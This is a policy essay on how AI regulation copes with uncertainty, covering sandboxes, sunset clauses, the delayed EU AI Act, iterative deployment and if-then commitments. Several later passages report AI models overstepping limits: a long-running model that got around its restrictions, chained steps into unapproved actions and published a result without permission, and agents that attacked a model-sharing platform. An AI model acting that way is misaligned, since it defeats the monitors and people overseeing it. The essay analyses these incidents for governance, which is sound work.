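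Some harms depend on how many people use a product. Clindamycin, one of the drugs on Nolla's list, is an antibiotic, and heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. If a cheap app made such prescriptions much more common, resistance could rise even if each prescription was reasonable. A count of side effects among 500 patients would not reveal this, or harms too diffuse to trace to one product.

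The product must also stay the same after the trial. In a sandbox the regulator has some control over this. Nolla's agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, allows changes to the company's proposal and safety protocol only in writing and with every party's signature. But companies expect to change their products, and trials give them reasons to. Doctronic, whose AI has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since early 2026, found that its system was sending some patients to a physician unnecessarily. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, one of its founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, and the other hoped to add more drugs. Both changes may well be sensible, but strictly speaking, a system tuned to approve more prescriptions is a new one, so the n in 3/n has to be counted again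 from zero.

The widest gap is between a product and the general-purpose model it may be built on. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* observes that regulators have typically designed sandboxes for narrow, well-defined problems, which makes them a poor fit for AI that cuts across many fields. A trial of a prescribing app can show whether the app picks the right cream. It would not show whether the underlying model could help someone write malicious software, and a flaw in that model might surface in hundreds of other products that never entered a sandbox. Speed also matters, because a single 12-month sandbox term in Utah is longer than open-weight models have needed to catch up with closed ones at hacking.

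Utah's officials seem well aware of these limits. Their rule is to be less willing to test a product the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. This is prudent, and it means that sandboxes mostly hold trials where their forecasts are likely to come true. A good record in sandboxes is therefore weak evidence about the AI systems that worry people most, because sandboxes do not admit those systems.

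### Do regulators learn from them?

Defenders can reply that sandboxes are mainly meant to teach regulators, so results from 500 patients do not have to prove that a product is safe. The OECD argues that sandboxes help regulators to spot risks early and refine requirements "before they are applied at scale". Utah's office likewise says that its main reason for signing agreements is to gather evidence. This kind of learning needs far fewer cases than proving safety does, because one alarming prescription can be enough to show that a drug does not belong on the list.

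Doctronic's pilot gives the reply some support, because Utah corrected it within months. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board demanded the pilot's suspension, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. The office did not suspend it, but set up a working group with the board that now discusses proposals before they are approved. The office also removed two drugs from the list and tightened the condition for loosening oversight. Under the original terms, physicians would have stopped approving each renewal in advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board also list an independent evaluation and clearer terms on liability.

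Results have come slowly and are still limited. After about three months, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

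So far regulators have mostly learned how to run trials and explain existing rules. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems and in December 2025 produced guidance to help companies comply with the AI Act. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, describes a similar document on the Act's requirements for AI medical devices. Companies will find such guidance useful, but it takes the rules as given. Utah's office lists five laws it has supported since 2024, including one on mental health chatbots, but its descriptions of them mention no pilot results. It is early, and the trials may still lead to rule changes.

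Europe's timetable left little room for this kind of learning. The sandboxes and the rules for high-risk systems were both due to start on 2 August 2026, so lessons from most countries' sandboxes could not have improved the rules before they applied. The Commission later proposed delaying the rules until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group of systems (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A country that opens its sandbox on the new deadline for sandboxes would have four months before that date to run a trial, write up the results and persuade the EU to amend its law.

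## What do sunset clauses and review dates assume?

A sunset clause ends a whole law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, much as a sandbox agreement in Utah ends after a year unless officials extend it. Two milder devices, on their own, leave the law as it is if nobody acts. A review clause requires someone to study the law and report by a set date, but the law continues whatever the report finds. An updating power lets officials change a number or a list within the law without a new vote.

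As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within a few months.

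That is fast by legislative standards, but it works only if the number still measures the right thing. Better training methods may let a capable model use fewer operations and fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware may bring unremarkable models above it. Changing the threshold can correct one of these errors only by making the other worse. The Commission can also add other indicators, or designate a particular model below the threshold if it knows what the model can do.

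### The theory of temporary laws

The classic analysis is *Temporary Legislation*, by the legal scholar Gersen (2007). Temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they lapse or continue if the legislature does nothing, but this default matters because passing legislation is so hard. A temporary law is usually easier to enact than a permanent one and harder to keep once its expiry date arrives. Before then, opponents have little reason to spend effort repealing a law that will soon end anyway. Gersen concludes that neither kind clearly takes less effort overall.

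The stronger argument is that deciding in stages lets legislators use what they have learned since the first vote, and lets a panic subside before they commit themselves. Gersen therefore recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where the first judgement is likely to be wrong. A permanent law is better when that judgement is likely to be right. Alexander Hamilton used the same idea to defend the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, arguing that Congress would have to reconsider the need for an army in public.

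Experience has been less encouraging. In the late 1970s many US states passed sunset laws that forced legislators to review whole agencies. The reviews took agencies and committees a great deal of time, seemed to achieve little, and soon fell out of favour. Gersen quotes Guido Calabresi's judgement that they had abolished only trivial regulations. But Gersen regards these laws as a special case, because they were meant to discipline bureaucrats rather than to learn about a risk. Kysar (2011) also rejects the broader claim, arguing that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The dispute is hard to settle because, as Bar-Siman-Tov points out, there are few empirical studies of how legislatures use temporary laws.

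Ranchordás (2015) extends the theory to new technology. When regulators cannot make informed predictions about a product, they can pass temporary rules and test them systematically, or use a "sunrise clause", which sets out the rules now but delays their start so that companies can adapt. To the objection that nobody can plan around a law that may lapse, Ranchordás replies in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be needed for laws to keep up with society, which makes them more dependable in the long run. *The Innovation State* (2015), Ranchordás's summary of the argument, recommends experiments in favour of innovation when the doubt is about which rules are best, but not when it is about risks to public health or safety. Much of the debate about AI concerns those risks.

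Legislators who rely on an expiry date assume that the date suits the pace of change, that useful evidence will exist by then, that the legislature will be able to act on that evidence, and that if it doesn't act, letting the rule expire will be safer than keeping it.

### Two American laws that came due

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress amended the law mainly when renewing it. In 2012 it only extended the law by five years. The 2024 renewal was much closer to what Gersen had in mind. It followed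 revelations that officials had improperly searched the collected data hundreds of thousands of times, and its supporters count 56 changes made in response, as CyberScoop reported.

It is less clear whether those changes worked. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But the 2024 law partly codified approval procedures the FBI already had, so the fall doesn't show how much the law added. When the next date arrived in April 2026, someone quoted by CyberScoop said "I don't think we know" what good the law had done.

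Congress passed short extensions and then, on 12 June 2026, let Section 702 expire for the first time. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes the reasons. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Some Republicans wanted officials to obtain a warrant before searching for Americans' data, a long-standing demand. A few days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless an unrelated election bill went with it. It is reasonable to consider who will run the agencies before giving them such a power, but none of these disputes arose from a new finding about how the surveillance worked.

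The lapse has changed little so far. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, existing court orders continue until they expire. They expire on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Roll Call reported in July that lawmakers had lost their sense of urgency, partly because the orders remain in force. A grace period makes a lapse safer, but it also removes much of the pressure the deadline was supposed to create.

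The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress gave it a ten-year term, and it expired at the end of September 2025. It lapsed for six weeks, and then again for a few days around the start of February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The February renewal changed only the expiry date, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, and industry groups want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

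In this case there was evidence, and it favoured renewal. A main worry in 2015 was that companies would share personal data, but recent inspectors' reviews have found no such violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A long renewal has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that it is stuck because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists on an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

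The delay matters for AI policy because the law's definitions do not mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The expiry date gave Congress a good opportunity to make this change, but it has only set another date. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although he thought the uncertainty might have kept new ones from joining.

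In both cases the sunset date forced Congress to return to the law. A review clause might not have done so, because agencies often miss their own review dates. The sunset date also gave anyone who could block renewal a chance to demand something else in exchange.

### Europe moves a start date

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had a sunrise clause of the kind Ranchordás describes. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education and migration, and a year later to AI built into regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later, less than a week before the first duties would have applied.

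Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to ensure that "the necessary standards and support measures are in place" (European Parliament, 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). This is a serious reason, because the Act's duties are general and companies depend on technical standards to translate them into specific tests and documents. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to guess what an inspector will accept, and a small firm may decide not to sell the product.

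But people whom such systems assess for jobs or services must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Some systems can stay exempt even after the new date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before then, it can keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Each extra month lets more systems qualify for this exemption, though companies that update their products often may soon lose it. The delay also put firms that prepared early for August 2026 at a disadvantage to firms that waited, which gives firms less reason to prepare for December 2027.

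Legislators made a wrong forecast about institutions when they expected the standards to be ready within two years. The delay could not have been based on experience with the duties, because the duties had never applied.

The Commission had proposed a way to avoid repeating the forecast. The duties would have begun six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with a final deadline in case it never did. Parliament and the Council rejected this trigger and chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But these were the Commission's final deadlines, so the trigger could only have made the duties start sooner.

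Other dates in the regulation look more like compromises than predictions. Companies with generative AI systems already on the market needed extra time to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission and the Council wanted to give them until 2 February 2027 and Parliament until 2 November 2026, and the three institutions settled on 2 December 2026.

The same regulation also contains the best recent evidence that Europe can adapt quickly. It bans AI systems designed to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, and it was in the published law by July. This was quick partly because the harm was easy to understand and few people defended it, and partly because legislators were already amending the Act for reasons unrelated to a scheduled review.

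### Calendar time and technical time

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall roughly 2,200-fold (13³) over a three-year review cycle. A task that costs $1 million in computing when a law passes would cost about $455 at the first review.

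The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year for problems from a US mathematics contest and 24.5-fold a year for another set of mathematics problems. Such differences compound and become very large over a typical review cycle.

| Time between reviews | At 3.23-fold a year | At 13-fold a year | At 24.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 13 | 25 |
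| 3 years | 34 | 2,200 | 15,000 |
| 4 years (the AI Act's general review) | 109 | 29,000 | 360,000 |

These figures describe how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, not how quickly the best models improve or how much harm they do. They matter most for a law that assumes an ability will stay expensive and therefore available to few people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. If that continues and a law is reviewed every three years, an ability that appears just after one review could be on home computers for two years before the next.

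If cost falls by a factor of k each year and legislators can tolerate a fall by a factor of F between reviews, they need a review every ln F / ln k years. With k at 13 and F at 10, this is about 11 months. Few legislatures could rewrite a law that often, which is a good argument for updating powers. But parts of a law go out of date at different speeds, because a threshold measured in operations depends on the price of computing and a ban on discrimination in hiring does not.

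In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing most of their own AI regulation for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules and that AI needed a national standard. The bill neither set one nor made the ban depend on Congress passing one. It therefore assumed either that AI would need little AI-specific regulation before 2035 or that Congress would provide it in time. At Epoch's rate, costs would fall about 140-billion-fold in ten years. That number is not credible, which is a reason to distrust any rule that needs a forecast over such a long period.

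The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Trump pursued the same aim in December 2025 with an executive order, in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because pre-emption (the overriding of state law) has to rest on federal law.

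### What is left when the law ends

Whether a law can safely expire depends on whether it restricted or permitted something. When a restriction ends, people can again legally do what it prohibited. For example, Congress let its ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, and sales became legal again. When a permission ends, the earlier restrictions return.

| Law or agreement | What it does | What follows if it ends |
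|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | Restricts sellers and buyers | Sales are legal again |
| Section 702 | Permits surveillance without individual court orders | Agencies need an order for most targets |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Protects companies that share threat information | Companies risk lawsuits and may share less |
| Utah sandbox agreement | Relaxes a rule for one company | The ordinary rule applies again |
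| Proposed state-law moratorium | Restricts state governments | States can regulate AI again |

Ending a permission is not always the cautious outcome. Letting the information-sharing law lapse, for example, makes computer networks harder to defend. With Section 702, people disagree about whether too much surveillance is more dangerous than too little.

The choice can be made more precise. Suppose that on the review date the legislature is deadlocked with probability s, and otherwise decides correctly. Let r be the probability that the law is still needed, G the harm from losing a law that is needed, and O the harm from keeping one that is obsolete. Then

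expected loss with a sunset clause = s × r × G

expected loss without one = s × (1 − r) × O.

A sunset clause is better if (1 − r) × O is greater than r × G, where r is the probability that the law will still be needed, O is the harm of keeping an obsolete law, and G is the harm of losing a needed one. The probability of deadlock cancels out, so it affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better. If a law has an 80% chance of still being needed, a sunset clause is better only if keeping an obsolete law would do more than four times as much harm as losing a needed one.

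This assumes that deadlock is equally likely with or without a deadline. If the deadline pushes legislators to agree and halves the chance of deadlock, the required ratio falls from four to two. If it mostly gives opponents something to bargain with, as it did in Congress, the ratio rises.

For a law that restricts dangerous uses of frontier models, G could be very large, and r may well rise as the models improve. A rule that prescribes a particular test is different, because new models can make the test useless within a year. If a statute contains both, legislators can let the test expire without putting an end date on the restriction.

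## What does iterative deployment assume?

A legislature that sets a review date has to guess how far AI will have moved by then. A developer that releases models in steps avoids this guess because it can review its safeguards with each new model, so the reviews speed up when the technology does. But the developer still relies on a forecast of how AI will progress. OpenAI is unusual in having written its forecast down.

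### OpenAI's continuity argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, contrasts two views of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person. OpenAI used to expect a "discontinuous" path, in which AI would go at one moment from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could only practise for the moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

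OpenAI claims that releasing models step by step has three benefits. Developers learn from real use how people misuse a model and how it fails. Society gets time to adapt, because AI improves only slightly with each release. People also get the benefits of AI sooner, which matters because withholding a useful product can do harm too.

OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

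The argument for iterative deployment depends on four assumptions about the future. The next system must resemble the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Failures must become visible while they are still small. Releases must be far enough apart for people to learn from each one. And the lessons must come from public use, although companies use their strongest models internally first.

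### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could stay coherent for a few paragraphs. Fearing misuse, the company released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says staged release leaves time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grow.

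Four research organisations studied the model in the meantime, including the largest version before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI gave the small final increase as one reason for releasing the largest version. This evidence came from controlled access rather than public use. After nine months of public releases, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

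OpenAI also had less control over the sequence than the schedule suggests. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. The company finished its schedule anyway to give future developers a test case.

In 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-2 release as an example of caution that had made sense when it expected AI to advance in sudden jumps. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had helped plan the release, publicly objected. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worried that OpenAI's new account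 put the burden of proof on people urging caution, so that a company would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The record mostly supports Brundage. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the largest version, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. The release was also partly a rehearsal. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that year that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. But a developer can rehearse for gradual progress as well as for a sudden jump.

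The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand what a model like that would do in the world. He supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers also use it to work out when to stop.

### Continuous does not mean slow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The response points out that forecasters call progress continuous when each new observation fits the trend in past data. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be too fast for any response. The earlier formula for the effect of delay assumes perfectly smooth growth, and even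 then exposure can multiply many times over before anyone responds.

OpenAI predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years. MIRI slightly overstates this as centuries of change in a few years, since OpenAI predicted when the change would start but not when it would end. Even if five centuries' worth of change were spread over 25 years, though, each year would bring 20 years' worth, and a legislature that needed three years to pass a law would see 60 years' worth of change before it finished.

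The MIRI author also rejects uncertainty as a reason to proceed and find out, arguing that scientists can make predictions from what they already know and that science doesn't require them to run an experiment that might kill everyone. Wildavsky set much the same limit on trial and error, which he considered a sensible policy only while society can survive the failures it learns from.

Smooth progress can also produce abrupt changes in what a model can do. For example, a model might have to get all 20 steps of a harmful task right to complete it.

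| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A laboratory that ran 50 attempts with the 80% model would more likely than not see no successes, and might conclude that the model could not do the task. With thousands of attempts in public use, somebody would probably succeed and might be noticed. This is an advantage of wide release, but a much less attractive one if a single success does serious damage.

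Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always meet those conditions. Mowshowitz counts several of the company's releases, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning model, o1, as plausible jumps in what AI could do.

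### Is it safer to start early?

Some people who accept the continuity argument also conclude that developers should move towards AGI soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the safest combination was a short timeline to AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from AGI to much more powerful systems.

The case has three steps. First, a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because safety research and regulation have a better chance of keeping up, and developers can use each generation of AI to help check the next. Second, a takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it begins early. Few companies are at the frontier now, so they might find it easier to agree to slow down, and there is less spare computing power. If developers paused while manufacturers went on making chips, whoever resumed could use a large stock of them at once, and capabilities would jump.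 Third, a month during the takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can study the powerful systems themselves instead of guessing about them, and legislators can see the kind of effects they tend to respond to.

The argument depends heavily on its last step, because starting early usually means less time overall. If starting early removes A months before the takeoff and adds B months during it, the trade is worthwhile only if each later month is worth more than A/B earlier ones. For example, giving up 12 months to gain four is worthwhile only if each later month is worth more than three earlier ones.

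The argument also assumes that a developer can influence how gradual the takeoff is. A company can bring AGI closer by working faster, but the speed of the takeoff may depend mostly on the technology. If a gradual takeoff were possible on a long timeline, that would be better than a gradual takeoff on a short one. The point about computing power is also awkward for OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company sought much more computing power than it had originally planned. Using existing chips may prevent a later jump, but paying manufacturers to make more speeds up the takeoff.

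In *Developing AI Risk Management*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) makes a more modest case for moving early, applying early release and iteration to safety practices instead of to models. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk partly because they focus on a specific set of accidents. AI's risks are much wider and vaguer, and the most worrying ones involve systems that do not exist yet, so there are no incidents to count. Mature risk management might take decades. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to adopt rough safety policies, find their faults in practice and revise them publicly. He would judge a company more by how often it revises its policy than by how rigorous the first version is.

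Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His proposal is easier to defend than the case for a short timeline, because a company can withdraw a bad draft policy more easily than a bad model. The danger is that a company may rely on the draft to release a model that a better policy would have stopped. Karnofsky concedes that working this way is much harder for governments, since every amendment to a law starts a new political fight.

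### A failure that the tests had missed

The best recent evidence for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes a model that OpenAI designed to work unaided for very long periods, and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored what the model did.

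The model began to fail in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody had approved. OpenAI paused access and made four main changes. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep following its instructions through long sessions, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing.

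Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The failures appeared during limited use, somebody with the power to act saw them, and the company withheld a valuable tool from its researchers until it had added safeguards.

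But this success supports only part of the continuity argument. The older models had not shown the problem, because they stopped when something blocked them. OpenAI learned about the new model by using it cautiously. This is good evidence for increasing access to a model in stages, but weaker evidence that a company can make its next system safe by studying its current one.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing the failures candidly, but doubted its fixes. Mowshowitz argues that iteration can work if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another only postpones a worse failure. Three of the four changes help people detect or interrupt bad behaviour. The fourth, extra training, was meant to make the model less inclined to behave badly. The replay measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not how often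 the model attempted them.

A footnote in OpenAI's account also counts against the idea that a quick response is enough. The model had published one of its results on a public website without permission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it. Six successive records on the same benchmark cite the result, including one set by another company's AI model. No harm came of it, because the result was only a better way to train a small language model, but if the model had published something dangerous, the same response would have been too late.

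### Does the next model resemble the last?

OpenAI tested a version of this forecast in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its replies and had a new model write replacements. They counted the unwanted behaviour in the new replies and used the count to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For one of the models, they registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of behaviour.

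The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors could be around ten times larger. The method would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

The researchers compared these predictions with the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Simulation did much better where the rate of a behaviour changed substantially. In those cases, where a warning mattered most, the old model's behaviour was a poor guide to the new model's, although its conversations were a good guide to the situations the new model would meet. Even the conversations may be less useful after a large advance, because people ask more capable models to do different things.

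The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it (1 − e^(−0.1)). It would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. Finding a minor fault through public use would do little harm, but a catastrophic failure would do unacceptable harm the first time it occurred.

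### Learning before release

OpenAI's argument in 2025 was mostly about learning from public use. By the summer of 2026, much of the important learning was happening inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over much of the work of solving researchers' technical problems. When an agent succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once.

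Within a month of the July account, OpenAI had slowed training as well as access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its safeguards because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because it had early evidence of a new model's hacking ability. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

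Under the new system, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. An hour is much less time than any legislature takes to respond, but the model in the July account got past one of its restrictions in about that time.

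The company's forecast has changed too. In September, Pachocki wrote that if AI continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three. He also wrote that researchers had no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that no lab was ready to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He still wants to improve safety by iteration, but with stronger evidence before each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The main check would then come before the model finishes training instead of after its release.

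On the same day, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, a problem close to the one it had described in July. OpenAI had evidently learned to look for this problem and caught it before release, but it had not found a way to keep it out of later models.

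By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This is a more realistic account of where failures can occur, but it leaves the public with less of the benefit that OpenAI originally claimed. Outsiders usually learn about a failure inside a company only if the company reports it, and society can't adapt to a model it hasn't encountered. If a developer improves its models internally for a year and then releases the result, the public gets a year's progress all at once, even if the developer made that progress gradually.

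## What do if-then commitments assume?

When OpenAI's long-running model began to get around its restrictions, the company had to work out its response afterward. An if-then commitment is an attempt to decide the response in advance, including a delay if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

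If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same one. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while a sceptic will expect little more than some extra testing. They need not agree on when a capability will arrive, but the commitment still depends on four other forecasts: that whoever wrote the list of capabilities foresaw the danger, that the developer will recognise when a model has crossed a threshold, that it can build the safeguards in the time left, and that competition from rivals will not lead it to abandon the commitment.

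### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky's main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, but a capable model might give expert advice to many more. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

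If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (its trained parameters) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or keep a copy, so it probably has to stop training once warning signs appear. Both safeguards are difficult. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can undo that training.

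Testing for the threshold is difficult too. The ideal experiment would ask people without expertise to make a real weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most developers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry instead. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Scores can also be too low, because a model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools.

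For these reasons, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the "then" part of the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near.

### How large a margin?

Anthropic's first policy of this kind, from September 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still that far below the threshold.

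Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year, the developer tests after every k-fold increase, and the tests give the alarm B-fold below the threshold. If a model narrowly avoids the alarm in one test, the next test comes only after another k-fold increase. In the worst case, the time left to prepare is then

ln(B/k) / ln g years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration of normal progress. With a sixfold buffer and a test after every fourfold increase (the interval in the policy's 2024 version), the developer could have as little as 2.2 months. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress, growth would be 81-fold a year and the time would fall to 1.1 months. Guaranteeing six months would require a 12-fold buffer at the normal pace and a 36-fold buffer at the doubled one. A buffer that a company sets at the normal pace may therefore be too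 small once progress speeds up.

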